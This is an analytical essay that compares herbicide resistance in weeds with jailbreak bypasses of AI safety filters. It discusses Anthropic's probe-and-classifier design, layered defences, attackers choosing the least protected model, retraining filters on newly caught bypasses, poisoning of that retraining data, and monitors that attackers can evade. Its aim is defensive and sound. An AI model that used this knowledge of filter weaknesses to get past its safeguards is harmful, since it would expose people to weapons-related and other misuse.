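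Tranel worked on the same study and is more favourable to mixing. In DTN Progressive Farmer's *Herbicide Resistance Strategies and Tank Mixing* (2024), Tranel accepts that mixing can select for general resistance but says it still slows resistance overall. In *Challenges facing the management of pesticide resistance*, the herbicide industry's resistance committee also still recommends combining or rotating modes of action, along with measures such as crop rotation. Glyphosate is less exposed to general resistance than many other herbicides, because the enzymes that detoxify them generally don't act on it. Even so, Evans and colleagues concluded in their original paper that mixing may delay resistance but is unlikely to prevent it.

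### A probe and a classifier

Rotating between two filters would be of little use to an AI company, because people could save their bypasses for each filter and reuse them unchanged when it came back into use. Combining defences is more promising. The final design that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic combines two ways of detecting a harmful exchange.

A language model turns each small piece of text it reads or writes into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights learned from examples, to score how harmful the exchange looks. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already calculates the activations. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each piece of text, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system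 averages the probe's scores over neighbouring pieces so that a single alarming word does not trigger it.

The probe checks every exchange, and a separate classifier also checks those that score high enough. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, and blocks the exchange if the total is too high. Anthropic ran this design alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month on real traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. OpenAI also uses a first classifier that takes little compute and a second that takes more, but its first classifier checks only whether an exchange concerns a sensitive subject such as biology.

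This arrangement differs from a herbicide mixture, in which each chemical can kill a plant by itself. The separate classifier never receives the 94.5% of exchanges that the probe lets through, so a bypass that the probe misses gets no second check. Such a miss is less likely because the threshold for a second check is low enough that the probe sends the classifier about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally blocks. When both score an exchange, a low score from one can outweigh a high score from the other.

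Letting either one block an exchange would be closer to a mixture, but it would also block more harmless requests. If each wrongly blocked 0.05% of exchanges and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly block nearly 0.1%. Farmers have a similar difficulty. Newman and Busi want every herbicide in a mixture used at its full rate, but admit that herbicide labels and crop safety often rule this out.

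A model's trained refusal and its classifiers do work like a mixture, since either can prevent a harmful answer. But if one of them is weak, it adds little, just as a low dose did in the algae experiment. Trained refusal alone stopped only 14% of the attacks on Anthropic's 2024 model, so an attack that got past the classifiers would probably have succeeded. GPT-6 Astra did much better than that model even with its classifiers switched off, which suggests that trained refusal can be a serious defence on its own.

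### Do the layers fail independently?

Suppose either of two layers can block an exchange, and each misses 1% of attempted bypasses. If they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If half of the attempts that get past the first layer also get past the second, one in 200 succeeds, so the second layer only halves the number of successful bypasses instead of cutting it by 99%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get dangerous information. None of these testers' attempts had been used to train the classifiers. The probe and a small classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than two separate classifiers did together. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the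 probe seems to catch some attacks that the small classifier misses.

The probe and the classifiers may not be independent even though they agree less, because they learned from the same kind of examples. In these experiments the probe also learned from another Anthropic classifier's judgements of how harmful each exchange was, so it could have picked up that classifier's mistakes. The researchers chose the weighting of the two scores using the same exchanges they measured the result on, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, though equal weights did nearly as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who attacked seven other safeguards, could not show that any two were independent.

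The exchanges were also a fixed collection, and layers that fail on different attacks today may later fail on the same ones. If only a bypass that gets past every layer works, and people keep and share the bypasses that work, then bypasses of this kind will make up a growing proportion of those in circulation. This would be the counterpart of general resistance in black-grass. Nobody has yet measured whether it happens to AI filters. Researchers could test for it by giving a new group of testers the combined system each year and checking whether the attacks that get past the probe increasingly get past the classifier too.

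If the system reveals which layer blocked an attempt, an attacker can defeat the layers one at a time, so their difficulties add up instead of multiplying.

The number of layers is a poor measure of protection. Anthropic's single classifier for whole exchanges seems to have done somewhat better in tests than the two classifiers it replaced. A new layer is less likely to fail at the same time as the others if it uses different information. For example, a company can check whether an account has set off the classifiers repeatedly, which doesn't depend on how any one request is worded. This is somewhat like hoeing, which kills weeds whether or not they resist herbicides. But the check can miss a person who already knows a working bypass, because they may never set off the classifiers.

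### Choosing the weakest model

Layering several filters on one model helps because an exchange has to get past all of them. When different companies use different filters on their own models, a person who wants a harmful answer has to get past only one company's defences, and can try several chatbots in an afternoon. A weed, by contrast, has to survive whatever the farmer sprays where it germinates.

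An attacker therefore needs to bypass only the least protected model that can answer the question. In FAR.AI's tests, a universal bypass cost an estimated $58 to find on the weakest of four models and more than $14,000 on the two strongest. If all four could answer a question equally well, doubling the cost on the two strongest would not affect an attacker willing to use any of them. Raising the cost on the weakest from $58 to $278, the cost on the next model, would make the answer nearly five times as expensive.

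The argument applies only to models that are capable of the task. If a model cannot explain how to make a nerve agent, a weak filter on it will not reveal how. For questions that almost any model can answer, attackers can choose from many models, including those with published weights, whose trained refusals can be removed for little money. For the hardest questions, there may be only two or three capable models, so the filter on each one matters a great deal.

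Having companies use different filters can make things better or worse, depending on the harm. Suppose each filter has a 10% chance of having a working bypass in circulation at a given moment. The table compares ten companies that share one filter with ten whose filters fail independently.

| | One shared filter | Ten independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies with a working bypass | 1 | 1 |
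| Chance that at least one company has one | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that all ten have one | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Someone who needs only one dangerous answer, from any company, is much better off facing ten independent filters than one shared filter. Variety makes it harder to stop that person unless every filter is strong, and companies would do better to share their best filter. Real filters fall somewhere between the two columns, since several companies have some weaknesses in common.

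Variety helps when the attacker can't choose the system. Someone trying to trick one bank's AI agent into sending money has to beat that bank's filter, and a weaker filter elsewhere doesn't help. Variety also helps when the main danger is that everything fails at once. If thousands of businesses rely on the same filter, one bypass might work against all of them before anybody can respond. Geer and colleagues saw the same danger in having Windows on nearly every computer.

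### Is there anything like a refuge?

A refuge dilutes resistance with susceptible seed, but a chatbot with no filter does not make bypasses for other chatbots any rarer.

A company could still reduce the number of people who look for bypasses. Many of them may want something fairly harmless that the filter blocks by mistake or because it is set cautiously. If a company gives verified vaccine researchers access with fewer restrictions, they have less reason to learn how to get round the filter, and so have fewer techniques to pass on. Chancellor's proposal to leave Instagram's restricted tags searchable relied on similar reasoning. Giving such users more access is probably the most sensible counterpart to a refuge, although it reduces the search for bypasses rather than diluting the results.

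A lenient model may also let people practise bypasses, since one that works on one model can work nearly as well on another, as Chang and colleagues found with small models. Leniency therefore makes most sense for requests that do little harm when answered. Leaving some dangerous requests unfiltered to protect the filter elsewhere would be much harder to justify, because the harm is far greater than the part of a crop that a farmer loses by leaving a strip unsprayed. Once a model has explained how to make a nerve agent, it has already done the harm that the filter was there to prevent.

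## Can a filter be replaced faster than a herbicide?

When glyphosate began to fail, farmers had nothing as good to replace it with, and they still don't. Chemical companies found a new mode of action about every two years from the early 1950s to the mid-1980s, according to Dayan (2019) in *Current Status and Future Prospects in Herbicide Discovery*. Discovery then almost stopped. According to *Improved herbicide discovery using physico-chemical rules refined by antimalarial library screening*, no company commercialised a new mode of action for 30 years, until the American company FMC announced tetflupyrolimet in 2019.

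### Why new herbicides became rare

Glyphosate's dominance of the market caused much of the shortage of new herbicides. *Herbicide Resistance Management* also attributes the shortage to stricter regulation and to mergers, which left few companies looking for herbicides. It puts the cost of discovering a herbicide and bringing it to market at nearly $300 million.

Few of the herbicides that companies have released recently or expect to sell by 2027 have a new mode of action. The last three in the table come from the German company BASF. AgriNews' *More tools to combat weed resistance* (2026) describes the company's plans.

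| Herbicide | What is new | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclopyrimorate | The mode of action | On sale |
| Tetflupyrolimet | The mode of action | Announced in 2019, for rice |
| Voraxor | One of its two chemicals, but not the mode of action | Expected for 2027 |
| Zidua PLUS | Only the combination | Federally approved, expected for 2027 |
| Ridivex | Only the combination | Approval expected in 2027 |

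*Targeted Protein Degradation for Agricultural Applications* notes that tetflupyrolimet differs enough from older herbicides to have its own group in the industry's resistance classification. But it is a rice herbicide, so it doesn't help a soybean farmer with resistant Palmer amaranth. Voraxor may help against waterhemp. Both of its chemicals block the same enzyme, PPO, and BASF's representative says it controls PPO-resistant waterhemp better than the company's existing product. A new chemical can therefore be useful without a new mode of action, though weeds that already resist related chemicals are closer to resisting it.

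Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues conclude that the industry has tried hard but failed to find a herbicide comparable to glyphosate. Researchers have also recently used an RNA spray to silence the EPSPS gene in glyphosate-resistant sourgrass, but the spray is still far from being available to farmers.

### Crops that tolerate several herbicides

Without new herbicides, seed companies engineered crops to survive more of the old ones. They added genes for tolerance to glufosinate, dicamba, 2,4-D or HPPD inhibitors to crops that already tolerated glyphosate. Farmers could then spray these herbicides over the growing crop, which exposed more weeds to them.

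Some weeds now resist the replacements too. In late 2025 the University of Illinois confirmed waterhemp that resists glufosinate. A BASF representative told AgriNews that resistance to HPPD inhibitors is also growing in Illinois waterhemp, so farmers there are using more of a product that contains dicamba. This is a salesman's impression, and BASF sells the product. But if it is right, resistance to HPPD inhibitors is increasing the selection pressure for resistance to dicamba.

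The international database shows how often glyphosate-resistant weeds also resist other herbicides. The table adds up the resistance combinations that Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues list for the database's 386 cases.

| Modes of action resisted, including glyphosate's | Cases |
|---|---|
| One | 269 |
| Two | 76 |
| Three | 20 |
| Four | 11 |
| Five | 8 |
| More than five | 2 |

Of the recorded cases of glyphosate resistance, 117, or 30%, also involve resistance to at least one other mode of action. One population of Palmer amaranth in Kansas resists six modes of action. The traits that protect weeds from glyphosate rarely protect them from anything else, so these weeds must have acquired other traits.

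These counts don't show that the newer crops caused the additional resistance. The most common combination is resistance to glyphosate and ALS inhibitors, with 40 cases. American farmers relied on ALS inhibitors before 1996, and new cases of resistance to them became rarer after 2000, so many of these weeds may have resisted ALS inhibitors first. The glufosinate case is stronger evidence, because glufosinate is one of the herbicides farmers adopted to deal with glyphosate resistance.

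Replacing glyphosate is also expensive. Embrapa estimated in 2017 that glyphosate resistance raised the cost of controlling weeds in Brazil by 57% where the problem was ryegrass and 235% where it was sourgrass. Weed control could cost up to 400% more in fields with both sourgrass and fleabane. Sales of the alternative herbicides rose by 230% to 2,650% from 2010 to 2020, depending on the product.

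### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic changed the design of its classifiers several times in about a year. The prototype that survived the first bypass contest refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute. In February 2025 Anthropic described an updated version that refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In May it put such classifiers on Claude Opus 4, at first only for biological weapons. By January 2026 it had built and tested three further designs, which did better against paid testers than the older design.

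Anthropic compared what the four designs cost to run and how much real traffic they refused.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with prompts and answers checked separately | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
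| Final system, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's announcement emphasises the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. If a chatbot answered a billion prompts a day, this would reduce refusals from 3.8 million to 500,000. But the older design in the table already refused 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new designs. Two of the new designs also refused less than the final one. The two figures measure slightly different things. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the system marked for refusal, including harmful requests.

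The final system uses about a twenty-eighth as much computing as the older design. Anthropic says it would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 23.7% was for a different model and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computing. A filter that needs little computing is easier to replace because the company can run the new one beside the old one on real traffic before relying on it, as Anthropic did.

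Only some of these changes are equivalent to a new mode of action. Training the same classifier on more examples is more like improving an existing herbicide. A filter that reads the answer together with the question, or uses the model's own activations, has information that the earlier design did not use. A bypass that depended on the filter lacking that information may stop working, even if nobody at the company has seen the bypass. Anthropic made both of these design changes in less time than a few seasons of herbicide field trials take.

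### Retraining on newly caught bypasses

Developers can also leave the design alone and retrain the classifier when somebody finds a bypass. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples this requires. They assumed that a developer could recognise a successful bypass after the model had answered, although too late to stop it. Their method then had three steps:

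1. A language model summarises how the bypass works and writes many similar ones aimed at other harmful requests.
2. The developer trains the classifier on these new examples and on ordinary harmless prompts.
3. The developer adjusts the score at which the classifier blocks a prompt, so that it refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

One study tested five ways of using bypass examples to defend three models, including GPT-4o, against six known bypass strategies. Retraining a classifier worked best. With a single example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of those strategies more than 240-fold on average, and that of variants the classifier had not seen more than 15-fold. Generating more variants from each example helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

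The models are now old, and the researchers chose the unseen variants themselves. Attackers with experience of the retrained filter might have found variants that were harder to block. The refusal figures also look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers used the same collection of harmless conversations to retrain the classifier and to test it.

By May 2025 this approach was part of a commercial system. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of strengthening the classifiers against a newly discovered bypass "within days to weeks", depending on its severity. Examples of bypasses come from Anthropic's reward programme, the outside firms it pays to look for them, its own monitoring, and government testers. Anthropic reports that American and British government testers built a program that gradually improved a weak bypass until it was universal,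 and that the company is using the result to improve its safeguards.

A retrained filter also depends on the quality of these examples. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that corrupting a small share of them can make the filter unreliable.

An update to a hosted chatbot reaches every user at once, whereas a farmer has to buy a new herbicide and spray it field by field. But a developer can't update downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and an open classifier stays the same until the business using it installs a newer version.

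### How long a bypass stays open

A bypass stays usable until the developer has noticed it and retrained the filter. If people find r new bypasses a day and each one lasts T days, the average number usable at any moment is r × T. Suppose people find one every 20 days and retraining takes 14 days. If the developer notices each bypass immediately, the average is 14/20, or 0.7. If the developer takes 60 days to notice each one, the average is 74/20, or 3.7.

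In the second case, cutting the retraining time from 14 days to one would only reduce the average from 3.7 to about 3. Cutting the time to notice from 60 days to ten would reduce it to 1.2. These numbers are invented, but a developer that retrains quickly may still have several bypasses open if it is slow to notice them. A bypass that the developer never notices stays open until some other change happens to block it.

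### Later guards against earlier attacks

Retraining a filter on new bypasses could make it worse at stopping old ones. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a July experiment, reported in *DARWIN*. They ran an attacking program that expanded its stock of bypass strategies from 50 to 200, while they repeatedly retrained a filter that classifies prompts on the program's attacks. Each of the 20 training rounds used 50 harmful and 450 harmless examples.

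The researchers saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages, then ran every saved attacker against every saved guard, with up to 60 tries for each harmful request. Later guards still stopped earlier attacks, and stopped them better than earlier guards did. This was not guaranteed, since old spam tricks had returned.

The experiment also tested new attacks on old filters, which the studies of commercial filters did not do over any long period. Later attackers got past the early guards, which were not updated, more often than early attackers did. The attacker saved at 150 strategies got past the guard saved at 50 strategies in 84% of cases. This is the closest result yet to the herbicide trials, though the attacker was a program and the stages were defined by how many strategies it had, not by years of use.

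Qi and colleagues also tested the guard on families of attack that neither the attacker nor the guard had used in training. These succeeded 54% of the time against the guard from the first stage and 26% against the guard from the last. When the attacker's stock stayed at 50 strategies throughout, they succeeded 49% of the time against the final guard, so the guard seems to have learned something general from facing a growing variety of attacks. The researchers did not adapt these test attacks to the guard's answers, and someone who did would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

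A filter trained against one attacker may still be weak against another. Two other teams had trained language models to refuse attacks from programs that kept improving. Qi and colleagues tested their own attacker on four of these models, and it succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases. Their own guard might do just as badly against another team's attacker, and the experiment doesn't rule that out because they built both the guard and the attacker.

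### Noticing that the inputs have changed

A developer can sometimes tell that people are using a classifier differently without knowing which prompts are harmful. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tests a monitor that looks only at the classifier's scores, which run from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful. It compares the most recent scores with a reference set from an earlier period by calculating

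D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, and the maximum is over all values of x. For example, if 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 70% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D is larger than it normally gets by chance.

Leong ran 800 simulations with four classifiers and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to raise the alarm. On the mixed traffic a real product receives, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong first recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

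These results give little evidence about whether the monitor would detect a new bypass. Most of the changed prompts in the simulations were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the scores shifted a lot. If only one prompt in 100,000 uses a new bypass, the expected share of scores below any given value can change by no more than one in 100,000, which is too little to detect in a window of 100 scores. A successful bypass also gets a low score, like an ordinary prompt. The monitor is better suited to detecting broad changes, such as a wave of harmful requests, but even then a change in scores doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate.

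Comparing the classifier with a second one can reveal individual bypasses. In another of Leong's tests, the attacker targeted only the first classifier. A second classifier flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first, and the best alternative flagged 46. In a separate test, the attacker knew about the comparison, and both classifiers gave low scores to 11 of 20 attacks.

Anthropic also checks conversations after they have finished. This monitoring can use slower, more accurate methods because no user is waiting, but by then the user already has the model's answer. Privacy rules and limits on how long the company keeps data also restrict what it can check.

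### Stricter filters and harmless requests

A developer in a hurry can stop more bypasses by blocking anything that resembles them, as Anthropic's quick patch for Fable 5 did to some extent. Qi and colleagues measured the trade-off between stopping attacks and blocking harmless prompts by varying their guard's training data. Their full method included harmless prompts disguised in the same ways as the attacks, so that the guard could not simply learn to block every disguised prompt.

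| Harmless prompts in the training | Harmless prompts allowed through in a difficult test |
|---|---|
| Plain and disguised | 80% |
| Plain only | 59% |
| None | 25% |

The two stricter guards caught more harmful prompts, but Qi and colleagues suspect that they were simply more cautious. A claim that a new filter stops more attacks therefore means little without the filter's refusal rate. A rate measured across all traffic can still mislead, because very few people ask about dangerous biology. A filter could refuse only 0.05% of all requests and still refuse a large share of those from vaccine researchers.

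Anthropic exempts some of these users from certain classifier actions. It first checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules, and it continues to monitor how the organisation uses the model. This is a little like making a crop resistant to glyphosate, because Anthropic can keep the filter strict for everyone else without hindering the people it wants to help. But the exemption is only for organisations that already have a relationship with Anthropic, so a student with the same question still has to get it past the filter.

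## Who has a reason to keep a defence effective?

A farmer who adds a second herbicide to the tank pays for it this season, but the benefit comes in later years and goes partly to neighbours. An AI company that spends more on its filter is in a similar position, because many of the people the filter protects are not the company's customers. How long a defence lasts therefore depends partly on whether those who pay for it also benefit from it.

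### Weeds that cross the fence

Economists describe weeds' susceptibility to glyphosate as a common-pool resource, like the fish in a sea, because it is hard to keep anyone from using it and each person's use leaves less for the rest. Agricultural Policy Review's *Pest Susceptibility Commons in Agriculture* explains that the cost of using it up comes later and may fall partly on other farmers. Washington Grain Commission's *Group effort needed* gives the example of a trail of glyphosate-resistant kochia, a tumbleweed, across a fallow wheat field. The farmer probably did nothing to select for the resistance, which came from somewhere else.

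Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second herbicide costs a farmer $30 an acre and keeps glyphosate effective, which is worth $20 an acre to the farmer and $20 to the neighbour. The table shows the farmer's gain or loss.

| | Neighbour adds the herbicide | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer adds it | +$10 | −$10 |
| Farmer does not | +$20 | $0 |

The two farmers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is $10 better off without the second herbicide, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both used it than if neither did.

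Real farmers may face a milder problem. USDA Economic Research Service's *The Economics of Glyphosate Resistance Management in Corn and Soybean Production* simulated two neighbouring growers over 20 years. A grower who managed resistance chose herbicides for the best long-term return, while one who ignored it considered only the next year's return. The study compared growers' average yearly returns per acre, giving later years less weight.

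| Who manages resistance | Maize and soybeans in rotation | Soybeans every year |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $378 | $183 |
| Only the grower | $336 | $155 |
| Only the neighbour | $319 | $159 |
| Neither | $312 | $155 |

Growers who rotate crops earn more by managing resistance, whatever their neighbours do. A grower who plants soybeans every year gains $24 an acre by managing it if the neighbour does too, but only four cents if the neighbour doesn't. Two such growers could therefore both go on not managing resistance and earn $155 an acre each, although they would earn $183 if they both managed it. A grower who leaves all the work to the neighbour earns only $159, so the two need assurance that the other will do the work more than they need penalties for cheating.

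The simulation used farm data from 2006 to 2009, when resistance was already spreading. In 1996 the losses would have seemed further off, and the extra herbicide would have taken longer to pay for itself.

### What weed scientists advised

Norsworthy, Ward and colleagues (2012), in *Reducing the Risks of Herbicide Resistance*, recommended twelve practices. They advised farmers to combine herbicides with different modes of action that work on their worst weeds, spray the full dose while weeds are small, check fields regularly, clean machinery and control weeds along field borders. Above all, they advised stopping weeds from setting seed, even when there are too few weeds to reduce that year's harvest.

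Farmers already followed some of this advice. Norsworthy and colleagues report a 2007 survey of more than 1,000 American growers of maize, cotton and soybeans.

| Practice | Often or always | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Plant seed free of weeds | 94% | 2% |
| Spray the dose on the label | 93% | 1% |
| Control weeds early | 89% | 2% |
| Use several modes of action | 39% | 28% |
| Clean equipment between fields | 25% | 54% |
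| Add tillage | 21% | 53% |

Growers favour resistance-management practices that also protect this year's crop, and tend to neglect those that require extra time or money and bring much of their benefit later. Only 28% of soybean growers regularly used herbicides with several modes of action, compared with 49% of maize growers, who had cheap alternatives to glyphosate such as atrazine.

Short-term cost mattered most to people who might not farm the same land next year. Tenants operated about 38% of American farmland, and some landlords required them to grow the same crop every year. In simulations by Fernandez-Cornejo and Osteen (2015, *Managing Glyphosate Resistance May Sustain Its Efficacy and Increase Long-Term Returns*), managing resistance lowered growers' returns in the first year but raised their total returns after two. A grower who expected to stay could have afforded the lower first-year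 return, so cost can't be the whole explanation.

Many farmers also expected a new herbicide to solve the problem, as glyphosate-resistant crops had done when weeds became resistant to the ALS inhibitors. Others thought resistance was outside their control. In one Australian survey, about 70% of growers suspected that their resistant weeds had ultimately come from neighbours, which gave them less reason to spend money on prevention.

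### Farmers who work together

In *Confronting herbicide resistance with cooperative management* (2018), Evans, Williams and colleagues simulated waterhemp on a square of farmland about 114 kilometres across. They assigned seven herbicide plans at random, first to single farms, then to groups of ten neighbouring farms, then to blocks of about a hundred. A plan failed when half of its fields contained at least one plant with a resistance gene.

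On single farms, every plan failed after about 10 to 12 years, because pollen blew in from farms that used only glyphosate. When whole blocks of farms used a mixture of five herbicide modes of action, they failed after 22.5 years. Blocks that used only glyphosate failed after six years, so farms that cooperated on that plan did worse than farms that didn't cooperate.

These results probably understate what one careful farmer can achieve. A field could fail by this measure even if the mixture still killed all its resistant plants. The simulated pollen also travelled further than field studies have found. Some of the same researchers had found that a neighbour's resistant waterhemp made little difference on real Illinois farms.

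Growers in Arkansas and North Carolina have tried to manage resistant weeds together, but such efforts are uncommon. Frisvold and Ervin (2016), in *Theme Overview*, judged that most public and private attempts to stem resistance had failed.

### Refuges required by law

The American government treated Bt crops differently from glyphosate-resistant ones. Bt crops carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins that kill certain insects. Because the plant itself produces a pesticide, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates it and can set conditions on its sale. Glyphosate-resistant crops produce no pesticide, and managing weed resistance remained largely voluntary.

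Under the rules in EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants*, growers of maize with one Bt protein against caterpillars must plant a refuge of ordinary maize equal to 20% of the crop in the Corn Belt and 50% in cotton regions. Seed companies must test insects for resistance every year, visit farms to check the refuges and act if resistance appears. A grower who breaks the rules two years in a row can lose access to the company's Bt seed.

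Many growers broke the refuge rules. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *How to Save Bt* (2020) cites industry surveys from 2011 to 2016 in which 11% to 46% of maize growers had not planted the separate refuge required of them. For some products, companies now mix ordinary seed into the bag, so growers plant the refuge along with the crop.

EPA considers refuges largely successful in delaying resistance, but they have not prevented it. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm to transgenic Bt cotton* counts 26 cases by 2020 in which resistance had made a Bt crop less effective in practice, up from three in 2005. The weed database lists 386 cases of glyphosate resistance. Comparing the two counts doesn't show that regulation explains the difference, because they define a case differently, and Bt crops and glyphosate cover different areas and act on different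 pests.

Refuges also slow resistance better in insects than in weeds. They work best when an insect needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive on a Bt crop. The rare survivors then mate with susceptible insects from the refuge, and their offspring, with one copy each, die on the crop. Many glyphosate-resistant weeds need only one copy, so their offspring with susceptible plants can survive spraying too. A law requiring a second herbicide mode of action could have worked better than one requiring farmers to leave weeds unsprayed, which might have cost them a lot and achieved little.

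Comparing countries that grow Bt cotton is more informative, because the crop and the pest stay the same. *Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) describes the case of pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton. In India, the government tolerated unapproved Bt seed that came without refuge seed, and resistance appeared in 2009, seven years after the official launch. China required no refuges, but from 2009 many growers there saved money by buying second-generation seed. A quarter of this seed grew into ordinary cotton, which served as a refuge, and resistance declined. Other things differed between the two countries, but the Chinese case suggests that a refuge can work without enforcement if it is the cheaper choice.

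### Who pays when a filter fails?

If somebody uses a bypass to help make a weapon, the victims suffer most of the harm. The AI company may lose customers, or its government may restrict the model, as happened with Claude Fable 5, but those losses could be far smaller than the harm. Suppose a better filter costs $2 million and prevents an average of $5 million of harm, of which $1 million would have fallen on the company. The filter is worth building, but the company would lose an average of $1 million by building it. A farmer who ignores resistance will at least have some of the resistant weeds in their own fields.

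Some companies have still spent heavily on filters, whether from conviction, concern for their reputation or fear of regulation. The large differences in Timm and colleagues' tests suggest these motives don't affect every company equally.

### Rewards and private reports

A bug bounty, a payment for reporting a weakness, gives someone who finds a bypass a reason to tell the company instead of the public. Anthropic has paid bounties for bypasses of its classifiers. Bounties appeal to people who want money or recognition, but not to someone who wants the answer the filter blocks.

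Bounties also work best on a filter that is already strong. Timm and colleagues found 63 universal bypasses on Grok 4.5 by random search. At $15,000 each, the top prize in Anthropic's first contest, those would have cost $945,000. Many of them probably used the same weaknesses, so a sensible company would pay once per weakness, but it would do better still to fix the weaknesses that are easy to find before offering a bounty.

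FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted copy of its results before publication and left operational details out of the public version. Governments, AI safety institutes, established security researchers and other leading developers can ask for the unredacted version. One company can therefore learn how a rival's filter failed and check its own.

Companies have reasons both to share such reports directly and to withhold them. If a bypass works on three companies' models, the company that pays to find it protects the other two by sharing it, so each may prefer to wait for another to pay. Sharing also tells more people about the bypass, which is dangerous if a recipient is slow to fix it. But a company that shares its reports can expect to receive some in return, and its users may already be trying bypasses they learned on a rival's product.

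### Closing accounts

Weeds that survive spraying do no lasting harm if the farmer destroys them before they set seed. Some Australian farmers instead destroy the seed at harvest. Norsworthy and colleagues report that burning the chaff in narrow rows killed up to 99% of ryegrass seed. Fire kills resistant and susceptible seed alike, so it works even if nobody knows how the weed survived spraying.

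A company can likewise close the account of someone who has got past a filter without understanding the bypass. But this doesn't block the technique, which the person may already have posted online or used to get the answer they wanted. A prompt can also be copied in seconds, much faster than waterhemp can reproduce, since the weed needs at least a week after pollination to produce viable seed.

The person can also open another account or go to another company. Seed companies face the same problem with growers who repeatedly fail to plant refuges. Each company must refuse to sell them its Bt seed, but as Carrière and colleagues point out, the growers can buy from a competitor. AI companies could stop banned users from switching companies by sharing lists of them, but then one company's mistake might shut a legitimate vaccine researcher out of every model.

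Bans can also conflict with bounties, because an honest tester and an attacker may send the same prompts. If testers risk losing their accounts, some will not report what they find. A company that wants reports has to say in advance what testers may do.

### A minimum standard

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, attempts to provide one. It lists common kinds of bypass and requires that no known or easily found example reliably get a model to help with a cyber attack or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

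The listed components can form more than 100 million different bypasses, so a developer can't pass by blocking them one at a time. But version 1.0 of the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. FAR.AI says that a model that fails the standard lacks protection its competitors already have, but that passing doesn't prove a model secure.

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness found in the tests belonged to a known class that other developers already defend against. If so, insufficient incentive holds the weaker companies back more than lack of a method does. This may be a little unfair to them, since the strongest filters took more than a year of work and a public description doesn't convey everything learned in that time.

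Unlike the EPA, FAR.AI can't keep a product off the market. It can publish a ranking, which may embarrass a company into improving its defences but also shows attackers which systems are weakest. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard. A company that wanted those contracts would then have a commercial reason to protect people who are not its customers.

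### One owner and several companies

Nobody owns weeds' susceptibility to herbicides, and no herbicide maker can alter a product that farmers have already sprayed. The closest farming equivalent to a filter update may be Australian cotton, where within a single year growers replaced every variety containing one insecticidal Bt protein with varieties containing two. In India, farmers kept growing unapproved one-protein cotton alongside its replacement, much as people keep using old copies of an open-weight model after a newer one appears.

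An AI company has even more control over a hosted product than Australia had over its cotton. Its users don't have to cooperate to keep the filter working, and their ordinary questions don't make it less effective, whereas every spraying of glyphosate leaves the weed population less susceptible. The shared-resource problem therefore largely disappears within one company's product, but harm to outsiders remains a problem because owning the filter doesn't make the company pay for that harm.

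Part of the shared-resource problem returns when several companies' filters have the same weakness. All of the filters are safer while few people know about it, and one careless publication can expose them all. How much this matters depends on how well bypasses transfer between filters, which nobody has measured well for the strongest commercial ones.

Because attackers can choose which model to use, AI companies are also in a position like that of the soybean growers. Improving one company's filter prevents little harm if an equally capable model with a weak filter is available, but much more if the other companies improve theirs too. Carrière and colleagues list small groups among the conditions that help people cooperate, and there are far fewer leading AI companies than farms. A few large firms also dominate the seed industry, and they coordinate on insect resistance through a joint committee,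 although competition between them seems to have limited their cooperation.
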